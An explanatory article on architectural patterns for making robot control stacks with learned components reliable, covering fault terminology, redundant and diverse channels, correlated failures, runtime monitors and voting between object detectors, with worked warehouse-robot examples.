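# Architectural patterns for reliable AI in robot control stacks

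## What is a robot control stack, and where can it fail?

A robot control stack is the software that turns sensor readings into motor commands. Engineers build it in layers that use each other's output, so a mistake in one layer can reach the wheels or the arm. Many of these layers now contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data. Engineers can rarely prove these components correct, but they can make the whole robot fail less often than its learned components do by adding spare sensors, monitors, backup controllers or checks on plans. Much of the evidence on how well this works comes from automated vehicles and aircraft, which have the same kind of stack.

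### From sensors to motors

A conventional robot control stack has five layers. Perception turns raw data from cameras and laser scanners into objects and distances. State estimation combines those readings over time into one estimate of where the robot is, how fast it is moving and what surrounds it. Task planning picks the next job, such as fetching a bin from aisle 7. Motion planning works out a trajectory that the robot can physically follow. Low-level control drives the motors along that trajectory and corrects deviations many times a second.

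*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a Stanford textbook (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), describes the stack as a graph of components that run at the same time but at different rates, each using the newest data it can get. In its example of a small drone, object detection runs at about 30 Hz (30 times a second), the 3D map updates at about 2 Hz, the trajectory planner runs at about 10 Hz and the flight controller at about 200 Hz. The flight controller therefore issues about twenty commands for each new trajectory, and that trajectory may be based on a map that is half a second old. A component can do harm if its output is late, not only if it is wrong.

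Neural networks do much of the perception in current robots. A learned policy, a trained function that maps the robot's observations to actions, can also replace the motion planner. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions, so one model handles perception, some of the planning and the generation of movement. *VLALagBench* (2026) describes the usual design, in which a vision-language model encodes the images and the instruction, and a second network, the action expert, produces an "action chunk", a sequence of future actions from a single call. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026) reports that a chunk typically holds 10 to 50 actions and that the robot calls the VLA π0 only once every 500 ms. Between calls, the robot carries out actions chosen from the earlier images, and a vehicle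 moving at 2 m/s would travel a metre in that time.

Some delay remains even if the robot calls the model more often. *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026) reports about 50 ms to get a camera image into the computer, 62 ms for the model and 15 ms from command to motion. These total roughly 127 ms, about half of it outside the model. At 2 m/s, that delay amounts to about 25 cm of travel.

VLAs are also too slow to drive most motors directly. *Threading Optimization for Vision-Language-Action Model Inference in Low-Cost Smart Agricultural Manipulation* (2026) reports that most run at 3 to 10 Hz, while industrial robot controllers require 500 Hz or more. Developers can keep a conventional controller underneath the VLA or stack learned components that run at different speeds, as the humanoid robot company Figure does. In Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, a slow network interprets the scene and the instruction,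 a faster one sets targets for every joint at 200 Hz, and a third handles balance and contact at 1,000 Hz. The company reports that this third network replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++. Figure's stack therefore has learned components in every layer down to the joint commands. Figure demonstrated it in a four-minute run of unloading and loading a dishwasher. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* pointed out that the company gave neither error rates nor the number of attempts, so the run is poor evidence of the system's reliability.

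### Faults, errors and failures

As a hypothetical example, a warehouse robot drives at 2 m/s and relies on a learned detector to see what is in front of it. The detector fails to report 1 in 1,000 obstacles in the robot's path in time for the robot to stop, a rate chosen for easy arithmetic. This rate is per obstacle, not per camera frame. If the robot meets twenty obstacles an hour, it misses one every fifty hours on average, and a site with a hundred such robots has two misses an hour.

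*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) provides the standard vocabulary for what goes wrong. A failure is an event in which the delivered service deviates from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error. Suppose the training images for the warehouse detector contained hardly any pallets in black plastic film. The resulting weakness in the network is a fault, and it can lie dormant for months. When somebody leaves a black pallet in the aisle, this input activates the fault, and the robot's map wrongly shows the aisle as free, which is an error. The failure occurs when the robot hits the pallet.

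If the planner had routed the robot down another aisle, the error would have disappeared without consequence. Avizienis and colleagues point out that, in general, a system's structure, especially its redundancy, helps determine whether an error becomes a failure. Every pattern in the table below acts after the detector has failed but before the robot does.

Usage of "error" and "fault" varies. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows an ISO/IEC/IEEE standard in which the error, often a human mistake, comes first and appears in the software as a fault. The older order is more practical for questions of architecture because it separates what is wrong inside the robot from what the robot does.

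Engineers also divide faults by origin. A random hardware fault is a physical event in one machine, such as a flipped memory bit or a failed camera. A systematic fault, such as a programming mistake or a gap in the training data, is part of the design and therefore present in every copy. A second computer running the same software protects against a failed processor, because two processors rarely fail at the same time. It doesn't help with the black pallet, because the same network given the same image will produce the same wrong answer on both computers. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) gives this as the reason plain replication, long the standard remedy in safety-critical systems, remains vulnerable when the components are learned.

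### Reliable, safe, available

Avizienis and colleagues define reliability as continuity of correct service, availability as readiness for correct service, and safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. The survey *Assurance of System Safety* (2019) collects probabilistic definitions of the first two, in which reliability is the probability that the system operates correctly up to time t, and availability is the probability that it is operational at time t.

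Safety, reliability and availability can conflict. A warehouse robot that never leaves its charger is safe but useless. Suppose the builder, worried that the robot will miss pallets in its path, adds a monitor that stops it at any shadow that might be a pallet, and this causes a false alarm after every ten minutes of driving. If the robot resumes by itself after 30 seconds, it is available about 95% of the time. If a worker has to walk over and reset it, which takes five minutes, availability drops to 67%. In both cases the robot may well be safer because it hits fewer pallets, but a mean time between interruptions of ten minutes makes it unreliable. Stopping is safe for this robot in most places, but a drone that switches off its motors in flight will fall.

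Anyone who claims that an architecture "improves reliability" should therefore also report how often the robot now stops or slows without cause.

### Why testing and proof fall short

Engineers check ordinary software against a written specification of what each part must do. For a learned detector, they have little to check against. Salay and Czarnecki (2018) argue in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* that people can state categories such as "pedestrian" only partly as rules and need examples for the rest. A training set cannot replace the specification, because a specification covers a potentially infinite set of inputs, while a training set is a finite list that is not guaranteed to represent what the robot will meet.

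Salay and Czarnecki also estimated how many of the verification and testing methods recommended by ISO 26262, the automotive standard for functional safety, still apply when a network has no specification or can't be interpreted. They weighted each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. Without a specification, the weighted share that still applies is about half for both verification and testing. With a specification but an uninterpretable network, it is 97% for testing but only 26% for verification. A camera-based detector usually has neither a specification nor an interpretable network. The scores count methods rather than faults found, so they are at best a rough guide to the loss.

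Rare failures are hard to rule out by testing alone. To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 obstacles, a tester needs about 3,000 obstacles in a row without a miss. To show that it misses fewer than 1 in a million, the tester needs about three million. These figures hold only if the test obstacles are a fair sample of those in the warehouse. Salay and Czarnecki note that safety-critical cases are often rare in the data, and that operating conditions can drift away from those in training. Misses are also spread unevenly across types of obstacle. The detector may see every cardboard box but miss most black pallets, so a change of packaging supplier could multiply the miss rate even if the software stays the same.

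This is part of why failure rates are so hard to state. Aviation expresses its requirements as failures per operating hour, but *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) found no broadly accepted technique for determining such rates for learned components. It mentions one claim to have done so, by the European aviation regulator and the company Daedalean in 2020, but the underlying method was not open to wider public scrutiny. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), from a working group of aerospace, rail and car companies, similarly put probabilistic assessment first among seven main challenges. Most builders therefore don't know their own detectors' failure rates as precisely as the "1 in 1,000" in the warehouse robot example.

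### The patterns

The simplest arrangement has a single channel, where a channel is one complete path that performs a function. The learned component must then provide all the safety the function needs. A VLA that controls the motors directly is a single-channel design, and so is the warehouse robot as described so far. Fenn and colleagues consider a single learned channel potentially acceptable where safety requirements are minimal, and unlikely to be acceptable where they are higher.

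Aviation has had alternatives for decades. Fenn and colleagues start from five patterns in the 1996 edition of ARP 4754, a recommended practice for developing civil aircraft. Partitioned design separates functions so that a fault in one cannot disturb another. Two of the patterns use dissimilar designs, in which differently built systems serve the same aircraft-level function, and one of these also requires the designs to be independent. In active-monitor parallel design, a monitor checks the main function and disconnects its output, or marks it invalid, if the check fails. In backup parallel design, a second function takes over when the main one stops working.

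The last two patterns each have a weakness that learned components make worse. A simple monitor checks only whether values lie in a permitted range, so it accepts "aisle free" even when the aisle is blocked. The backup pattern relies on the main function to detect its own failure, and a detector that has missed a pallet gives no sign of it. Fenn and colleagues therefore look at the combination, in which a separate monitor triggers a conventionally built backup. This is the core of runtime assurance, the family of designs that check an untrusted component during operation and override it if necessary. They see compelling evidence that the combination works in aviation, but for learned functions at the highest criticality they find it unclear whether builders can meet two of the conditions. The learned function must still reach at least the middle of aviation's five assurance levels. The monitor,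 which is often itself learned if it checks for unfamiliar inputs, must correctly detect all of the function's failure conditions under all operating conditions.

They also examine three newer proposals. Value overriding replaces an uncertain estimate, such as road friction, with a worst-case value, which helps only if the network's uncertainty estimates are reliable. Function modification corrects the output by a proven margin. One version enlarges a detector's bounding box enough to guarantee that it contains the whole object, but this doesn't help when the detector misses an object entirely, as with the black pallet. Input partitioning uses a conventional channel for inputs that the network is known to handle poorly. One collision-avoidance system for drones uses neural networks for most inputs and a lookup table for the rest, though Fenn and colleagues judge that the main benefit there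 is saving memory and power.

Which kinds of fault a pattern addresses can depend on where its parts run. In *SafeDSE*, a tool for choosing safety architectures (Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki, 2026), a checker that runs on the same processor core as the component it checks covers only systematic faults, because a broken core disables both. To cover random hardware faults, the checker must run on another core. In the *SafeDSE* catalogue, a single checker covers both kinds of fault only if that other core is also of a different type. The table extends the two catalogues with safety filters and plan checking.

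| Pattern | What it adds | Faults it addresses | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single channel | Nothing | None | The component is good enough alone |
| Partitioned design | Barriers between functions | Spread of any fault to other functions | No leak across the barrier |
| Identical spare channel | A copy that takes over | Random hardware faults | Separate hardware; a visible failure |
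| Two channels compared | A second channel; output only when both agree | Random hardware faults; systematic ones if the designs differ | The robot can afford to lose the function |
| Dissimilar channels with a vote | Two or more other versions and a voter | Random hardware and systematic faults | The versions rarely fail on the same input |
| Active monitor (doer/checker) | A checker on inputs or outputs | Systematic faults; hardware faults if on separate hardware | The checker can recognise a bad output |
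| Backup | A second, often simpler function | Loss of the main function | Something detects the loss |
| Runtime assurance, including Simplex | A monitor, a switch and a verified backup controller | Unsafe behaviour of the learned component, from any cause | The switch comes while the backup can still keep the robot safe |
| Safety filter | A minimal correction to each proposed action | Unsafe commands, mostly from systematic faults | A correct picture of the robot's state and surroundings |
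| Value overriding, function modification | A worst-case value or a safety margin | Uncertain or imprecise outputs | Trustworthy uncertainty; the object was detected at all |
| Input partitioning | A conventional channel for known weak inputs | Known systematic weaknesses | Knowledge of where the network is weak |
| Plan checking | A test of each plan against rules before execution | Systematic faults in a learned planner | Rules that cover the actual hazard |

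The third column lists kinds of fault but gives no amounts. Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki do not compute failure rates for their patterns, and they exclude design faults that recur in every implementation of the software. A blind spot shared by two neural networks would be such a fault. For the warehouse robot, adding a second detector of a different make might prevent nearly all missed pallets or hardly any, depending on how often both detectors miss the same pallet.

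## When is a combination more reliable than its parts?

The chance that two detectors miss the same obstacle is easy to calculate if their misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other. Real detectors rarely meet this condition, so the independent case is best treated as a benchmark.

### Two channels and three

Let p be the probability that one channel misses an obstacle. If the warehouse robot has two channels in parallel and stops when either reports something, it hits an obstacle only when both miss it. If the channels are independent, the probability that both miss is p × p = p². With p = 0.001, the robot misses one obstacle in a million. The fleet of a hundred robots meets 2,000 obstacles an hour, so it would go from two misses an hour to one every 500 hours.

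This arrangement increases false alarms. If each channel independently reports a phantom obstacle with probability f, and either report stops the robot, then the robot stops unnecessarily with probability 2f − f², nearly twice as often as with a single channel.

Three channels with a majority vote make both kinds of mistake less often than a single channel does. The robot misses an obstacle if at least two of the three channels miss it. There are three ways for exactly two to miss, each with probability p²(1 − p), and all three miss with probability p³. The total is 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³. For p = 0.001 this is about three in a million, three times the rate of two parallel channels. A phantom obstacle also needs two votes, so with f = 1%, false alarms drop from about 2% with two parallel channels to about 0.03%.

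Majority voting helps only if p is below one half. At p = 0.5 the majority is wrong exactly as often as a single channel, and above that it is wrong more often. Even a detector that misses far fewer than half of all obstacles may well miss more than half of one kind.

The formulas also leave out any part that the channels share. Suppose both detectors use the same camera, and dirt on the lens hides 1 obstacle in 10,000. The joint miss rate then rises from 1 in a million to about 101 in a million, and nearly all of those misses come from the dirt. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause makes two or more channels fail.

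### Correlated misses

The correlation coefficient ρ measures how strongly the misses go together. It is 0 for independent channels and 1 for channels that always miss the same obstacles. If both channels have miss rate p, they both miss an obstacle with probability

p² + ρp(1 − p).

To see why, count a miss as 1 and a detection as 0. Each channel's result then has variance p(1 − p). The covariance of the two results is ρ times that variance, and it is by definition the amount by which the joint miss probability exceeds p². For the warehouse robot with p = 0.001, the formula gives these figures:

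| Correlation ρ | Joint misses per million obstacles | Average time between misses in the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 500 hours |
| 0.01 | 11 | 45 hours |
| 0.1 | 101 | 5 hours |
| 0.6 | 600 | 50 minutes |
| 1 (same as one channel) | 1,000 | 30 minutes |

If two detectors each miss a fraction p = 0.001 of cases, a correlation of ρ = 0.01 between their misses makes joint misses eleven times as frequent as they would be under independence. When p is small, ρ is roughly the share of one detector's misses that the other repeats. At ρ = 0.6, both detectors miss about 6 cases in 10,000, so adding the second prevents only 40% of the first one's misses. Correlation also reduces the benefit of improving the detectors, because halving p at the same ρ only roughly halves the joint miss rate instead of cutting it to a quarter.

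### Why separately built channels fail together

Two teams that work independently can still build channels with correlated failures. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained this with a model of N-version systems, which run several implementations of one function and combine their outputs. They considered the population of programs that programmers might write to one specification. For each input x, let θ(x) be the fraction of those programs that fail on x. Later authors call θ the difficulty function.

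Now draw two programs at random. On a given input x, both fail with probability θ(x)². The probability of a joint failure over all inputs is therefore the average of θ², while independence would give the square of the average of θ. The average of a square exceeds the square of the average by the variance, so

P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ).

The variance is zero only if practically every input is equally difficult. Otherwise, the two programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even though the programs were selected independently.

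The black pallets from the warehouse show how large the effect can be. Suppose 1 obstacle in 600 is a black pallet, and every available detector independently misses a random 60% of black pallets and no other obstacles. Each detector then misses 0.6/600, or 1 in 1,000 obstacles. Two detectors miss the same black pallet 36% of the time, so both miss 0.36/600, or 6 in 10,000 obstacles. These are the figures for ρ = 0.6, although the only link between the detectors is that both often miss black pallets.

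A majority vote among three such detectors would be worse than a single detector. At least two of the three would miss 64.8% of the black pallets, so the vote would miss 10.8 in 10,000 obstacles, against 10 for one detector. Adding more voters would make it worse, because each detector misses more than half of the black pallets. If any one of the three detectors could stop the robot, they would together miss only 3.6 in 10,000 obstacles but raise more false alarms. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture shared errors, because the probability of such errors varies with the input. This example supports their doubt, since ρ = 0.6 determines the result for two channels but not for a vote among three.

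In 1989 Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to forced diversity, in which the builder deliberately uses different methods for the two channels. Each method has its own difficulty function. As Rushby, in *Architecture, Arguments, and Confidence*, gives the result, the probability of a joint failure is

p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, in which case two channels fail together less often than independent ones would. Suppose a camera detector misses only pallets wrapped in black film and a laser scanner misses only glass panels, so they never miss the same obstacle. If the black film also reflects too little laser light for the scanner, the covariance becomes positive and much of the benefit disappears. A second channel with mediocre average reliability can therefore improve the combination more than an excellent one that tends to miss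 the same obstacles as the camera. Rushby adds that the difficulty functions and their covariance are hard to estimate, so the model is better for explaining what to look for than for calculating a particular robot's reliability.

### The Knight–Leveson experiment

The best-known test of independence is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two American universities each write the same program from one specification, and told them not to discuss it with each other. The program processed simulated radar echoes and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random acceptance tests, which differed between versions so that they wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and counted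 a failure whenever any of a version's 241 outputs differed from those of a heavily tested reference program.

The programs were individually good: six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced only about 130 such inputs. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed. Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.5, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

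About half of the faults found involved two or more programs. A program can test whether three radar points lie on a line by checking whether the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. One of the resulting programs failed 231 times and another failed 37 times, and the first failed on every input that made the second fail. In the preliminary analysis, all the common faults involved programs from both universities, so a shared teacher can't explain them.

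The result drew sustained criticism from Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They objected that the students in the experiment had followed a casual process, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a problem specified in six pages left little room for the versions to differ. Avizienis and Lyu pointed to their own project, in which paid two-person teams wrote six versions in six languages. Of the 82 faults removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

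In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, which quotes these objections at length, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults is the wrong test, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The UCLA project had published neither failure rates nor a test of independence. Its 64-page specification had also prescribed the algorithms, which left less room for diversity. A later experiment led by NASA, with 20 versions from four universities and Kelly on the team, also rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently.

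Knight and Leveson have the better case on the question of independence itself, since their critics offered no contrary measurement. Whether a stricter process would reduce shared failures remained open, and Knight and Leveson called for controlled experiments to test it. Cai, Lyu and Vouk still described fault correlation as a "debatable topic" in their 2005 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*.

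Voting still improved reliability in the experiment. According to the reply, combinations of three versions failed on average 0.00004 of the time, against 0.0007 for single versions. That is an improvement of about 18 times, compared with nearly 500 times if failures had been independent (3p²). Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, used Knight and Leveson's data and a programming competition with thousands of entrants to conclude that diversity lowers the failure probability by one to two orders of magnitude on average. These averages come from small programs with exact specifications, which learned detectors lack. A builder also can't use them to determine how much a particular pair of channels will improve reliability. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical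 Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify the assumption of independence for very low failure rates.

### Programs written by language models

N-version programming has remained rare because paying a separate team to write each version is expensive. Large language models can now write extra versions cheaply, and *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) examines whether those versions fail independently. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming-competition problems in five programming languages, with three styles of prompt. The researchers discarded the 41% of programs that failed basic tests and compared the failures of the rest. On ordinary inputs, about 66% of the pairs of faulty programs had failures that overlapped significantly more than chance would explain. On edge cases,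 such as inputs of the maximum size, the share was 72%.

They also measured "redundancy effectiveness", the reliability gained by voting divided by the gain that independent failures would have produced. Reliability here means the probability of passing every test for a problem. It rose from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 with three voters and 0.91 with five. The effectiveness was 0.43 with three voters and 0.44 with five, so voting achieved less than half of the gain expected from independent failures. When all the programs came from the same model, the effectiveness fell to 0.27 with three voters and 0.24 with five. Varying the programming language helped a little, and varying the prompt hardly helped at all.

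The independence benchmark in this study treats all tests as equally difficult. Part of the shortfall therefore comes from differences in test difficulty, the effect Eckhardt and Lee described, and would appear even if the models had nothing in common. The cause matters little to a builder, since a robot also receives inputs of unequal difficulty.

The choice of partners made a large difference. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose failures overlapped least, reached an effectiveness of 0.69 with five voters. One pairing of weak models had a negative effectiveness with five voters, much like the three detectors voting on black pallets. The best pairing had a reliability of 0.97, slightly below the 0.98 that its stronger member, GPT-OSS, reached alone. A builder should therefore compare a proposed vote with the best single channel, not with the average one. The twelve models do not include the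 largest frontier systems, and short competition problems are very different from robot software, so the exact percentages may not carry over.

### Adding a monitor

If a monitor watches a primary component and triggers a fallback such as braking, four probabilities, all per obstacle, determine the result:

- p, that the primary fails dangerously
- c, the detection coverage, which is the fraction of those failures that the monitor catches in time
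- a, that the monitor raises a false alarm when the primary is working correctly
- b, that the fallback itself fails dangerously once triggered

The system can fail in two ways. Either the primary fails and the monitor misses it, with probability p(1 − c), or the monitor triggers the fallback and the fallback fails. The monitor triggers it after a caught failure, with probability pc, or after a false alarm, with probability (1 − p)a. Together this gives

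P(system fails) = p(1 − c) + b[pc + (1 − p)a].

Suppose the warehouse robot's monitor catches 90% of misses and raises a false alarm at 2% of the other obstacles. In one emergency stop out of a hundred, a load slides off into the aisle, which counts here as a dangerous failure. Per million obstacles, the monitor's misses cause 100 failures and emergency stops cause about 209, nearly all of them after false alarms. The total is 309, down from 1,000 without a monitor, but the fleet makes about 40 needless stops an hour.

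The builder might make the monitor more sensitive, so that it catches 95% of misses but raises a false alarm at 10% of the other obstacles. Uncaught misses fall to 50 per million, but the fallback's failures rise to about 1,009, so the robot fails slightly more often than it would with no monitor. False alarms waste working time, and they also add failures unless stopping is perfectly safe (b = 0).

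The coverage c is often the least certain of the four. Engineers could measure it by fault injection, deleting random objects from the detector's output and counting how often the monitor catches the deletion. Suppose it catches 99% of the deletions, most of which are ordinary cardboard boxes. The formula then predicts 10 uncaught misses per million obstacles. But the detector's own misses are mostly black pallets, and a monitor that uses a similar network on the same images may catch only 40% of those. The true figure is then 600 per million, the same as for two parallel detectors with ρ = 0.6. Rushby points out that the Littlewood–Miller formula applies to a primary system and its monitor just as it does to two redundant channels.

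Ghanem (2026) measures this in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* by dividing the checker's miss rate on the builder's own flaws by its miss rate on flaws planted independently. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a higher ratio indicates shared blind spots. The paper is about AI models that write and test software, but the method works for any monitor. In the warehouse, the ratio would be 0.6 divided by 0.01, or 60. Injected faults are still useful for testing whether the monitor works at all, but only genuine failures of the primary can give the value of c for the formula. Those failures are slow to collect. At one miss per 1,000 obstacles, a hundred misses take about 100,000 obstacles.

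The value also goes out of date when someone retrains the primary. Bloomfield and colleagues retrained a neural network that detects attacks in network traffic, and its accuracy rose from 97.7% to 99%. Yet of the 170,603 test cases, the retrained network got 784 wrong that the original had classified correctly. They warn that in a vehicle with a camera channel and a laser channel, retraining the camera network could remove its ability to cover for certain laser failures. The combination could then become less reliable even if the camera network became more accurate on average. They had not studied whether this happens in practice, but their results did not rule it out.

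### A complex channel and a simple one

It is hard to establish how strongly the failures of two complex channels are correlated. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a special case that avoids this problem. Channel A is complex and certain to contain faults, so engineers can claim only that it fails rarely. Channel B is so simple that it may contain no relevant faults. Littlewood and Rushby call channel B "possibly perfect", meaning that it may never cause a critical failure, however long it operates.

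The idea came from the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code and was required to fail no more than 1 in 1,000 times when the reactor needs to shut down. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler. Either system can shut the reactor down.

Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen occasion, and let p_B be the probability that B is imperfect. Note that p_B isn't a failure rate. It is the probability that B contains any fault that could ever cause a critical failure. The argument then takes three steps:

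1. If B is perfect, the system cannot fail, because B always acts when it must. The system can therefore fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
2. Whether B is perfect is a fixed fact about its design, and the same on easy and difficult occasions. If p_A and p_B are known, a failure of A on one occasion gives no information about whether B is perfect. The two events are independent in this sense, and their joint probability is p_A × p_B.
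3. An imperfect B would still work on many of the occasions on which A fails. The true probability of system failure is therefore at most p_A × p_B.

The multiplication is legitimate here because difficult inputs can correlate the failures of two fallible channels but can't make a perfect channel imperfect. If the warehouse detector has p_A = 0.001 and assessors put the probability that a simple backup is flawed at 5%, the bound is 50 misses per million obstacles. That figure is an average over a 95% probability that design flaws never cause a collision and a 5% probability that they cause as many as one per 1,000 obstacles, so two fleets with the same assessment could have very different collision records.

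The argument requires that either channel can put the robot in a safe state on its own, for example by stopping it. It also requires that hardly any additional machinery connects the channels, since the formula doesn't cover faults in that machinery. Random hardware faults need a separate calculation. The bound covers only failures to act. Two channels that can each stop the robot will cause more unnecessary stops, which Littlewood and Rushby analyse separately.

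Evidence for a small p_B must come mainly from the design, for example a formal specification that captures the critical properties and a proof that the implementation meets it. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* considers how the record of similar earlier systems can contribute. Nobody knows p_A and p_B exactly. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues point out that an assessor's beliefs about the two won't be independent. If one misunderstood hazard would raise both numbers, multiplying the best estimates gives too low a result. Littlewood and Rushby offer a more conservative bound for this case, which needs three estimates instead of two.

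For a robot, the hardest condition to meet is probably that B must include its sensor. Littlewood and Rushby apply perfection to the whole design of a channel, not just its software, and warn that sensor processing can be a single point of failure in an otherwise diverse system. A camera network can hardly qualify as "possibly perfect", because there is no complete specification of a pallet to prove it against. A laser scanner that cuts power to the motors whenever anything enters a fixed zone is a better candidate. But if the scanner scans only at ankle height and a load sticks out of a shelf at chest height, B is certainly imperfect, so p_B is 1 and the bound is no better than the miss rate of the camera detector alone.

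## Does voting between perception models reduce errors?

Voting between perception models usually does better than the average model in the group, but in most published tests it does little better than the best model, and sometimes worse. The main reason is that some inputs are difficult for every model, as Eckhardt and Lee argued for versions of a program. Object detection is harder to vote on because each detector outputs a list of boxes whose length isn't known in advance, so the voter must work out which boxes refer to the same object before counting votes.

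### Matching boxes and counting votes

Each box comes with a class, such as "pallet", and a confidence score. To decide whether boxes from two detectors refer to the same object, the voter checks that the classes agree and calculates the intersection over union (IoU), which is the area where the boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover together. The IoU is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. A common threshold is 0.5, which is the IoU of two equal-sized boxes when one is shifted sideways from the other by a third of its width. The voter groups matching boxes and counts the detectors in each group.

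Casado-García and Heras introduced three rules for deciding which groups of boxes to keep in *Ensemble Methods for Object Detection*. The affirmative rule keeps every group, even if it contains a single box. The consensus rule keeps a group if at least half of the detectors contributed to it. The unanimous rule requires all of them. With an even number of detectors, consensus is weaker than a true majority, since two votes out of four are enough.

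Suppose the warehouse robot has three detectors that fail independently. Each misses 10% of pallets and reports a phantom pallet at a given spot in 2% of images. The rules then give these results:

| Rule | Pallets missed | Phantoms accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 10% | 2% |
| Affirmative | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| Consensus (two of three) | 2.8% | 0.12% |
| Unanimous | 27.1% | 0.0008% |

The affirmative rule suits a robot that can stop safely and with little disruption, and the unanimous rule suits one for which a false alarm is worse than a miss. The matching step can also introduce errors of its own. If two detectors draw such different boxes around a half-hidden pallet that their IoU falls below 0.5, the voter counts the pallet as two objects with one vote each. With three detectors, the consensus rule then removes the pallet from the output even though two of them found it.

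### Five detectors in a simulated town

Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, tested these rules with five detectors of different designs on 2,000 images from a car in the driving simulator CARLA. The simulator supplies the correct box for every object. They scored detection by mean average precision (mAP), which rises from 0 towards 1 as a detector finds more of the objects with fewer false or badly placed boxes. RetinaNet was the best single detector at 0.588, followed by FCOS (0.570), RT-DETR (0.530), YOLOv8n (0.522) and SSD (0.427).

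The mAP of a combination depends on the voting rule, so Nagao and Machida also defined two measures that don't. For each image, they collect all real objects and all phantoms that any detector reported. A detector makes an error on an item if it misses a real object or reports a phantom. Then

Cov_OD = 1 − (share of items on which every detector is wrong)

Cer_OD = 1 − (share of items on which at least one detector is wrong),

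with both shares averaged over all images. If two detectors both find a person, only one finds a bicycle and neither finds a dog, Cov_OD is 2/3 and Cer_OD is 1/3. Cov_OD is thus an upper limit on what any voting rule could get right, and Cer_OD is what remains if the voter resolves every disagreement wrongly.

Nagao and Machida started with YOLOv8n and added the other detectors one at a time:

| Detectors | Newest member | mAP, unanimous | mAP, consensus | mAP, affirmative | Cer_OD | Cov_OD |
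|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | YOLOv8n | 0.522 | 0.522 | 0.522 | 0.806 | 0.806 |
| 2 | RT-DETR | 0.521 | 0.580 | 0.580 | 0.725 | 0.904 |
| 3 | RetinaNet | 0.481 | 0.560 | 0.584 | 0.700 | 0.932 |
| 4 | FCOS | 0.493 | 0.609 | 0.588 | 0.667 | 0.950 |
| 5 | SSD | 0.410 | 0.559 | 0.563 | 0.628 | 0.956 |

Cov_OD and Cer_OD are on a different scale from mAP. They count an image with no objects and no detections as fully correct, which is one reason YOLOv8n alone scores 0.806 on them but only 0.522 in mAP. With five detectors, at least one is right on 95.6% of items, and all are right on 62.8%. On the roughly one third of items where only some detectors are right, the voter has to choose between their outputs without access to the correct answer.

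The consensus rule did best with four detectors, scoring 0.609, about 0.02 above RetinaNet alone. With four detectors, only two votes are needed, so the rule is closer to the affirmative rule than its name suggests. Adding the fifth detector, which was the weakest, also raised the requirement to three votes, and the score fell to 0.559. Under the unanimous rule, all five detectors together scored lower than SSD alone.

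Nagao and Machida then added two detectors from the YOLO family and tested all 35 possible groups of three. The best consensus vote scored 0.571, which did not beat RetinaNet alone. The best affirmative vote scored 0.593, beating RetinaNet by 0.005. The paper gives no error margins, and a lead that small on one set of images could easily be chance.

A high Cov_OD doesn't guarantee that voting will work well either. FCOS and SSD had the highest Cov_OD of all pairs, at 0.929, but combining them under the affirmative rule gave an mAP of 0.551, less than FCOS achieved alone. Across the 35 groups of three, Cov_OD correlated with mAP at 0.72 under the affirmative rule, 0.61 under the consensus rule and 0.41 under the unanimous rule. Part of the problem is that phantoms can raise Cov_OD. Suppose two detectors miss the same two pallets out of ten and make no other errors, so that Cov_OD is 0.8. Adding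 a third detector that misses the same two pallets and reports ten phantoms raises Cov_OD to 0.9, because the other two detectors correctly don't report the phantoms, but the robot is no better at finding pallets.

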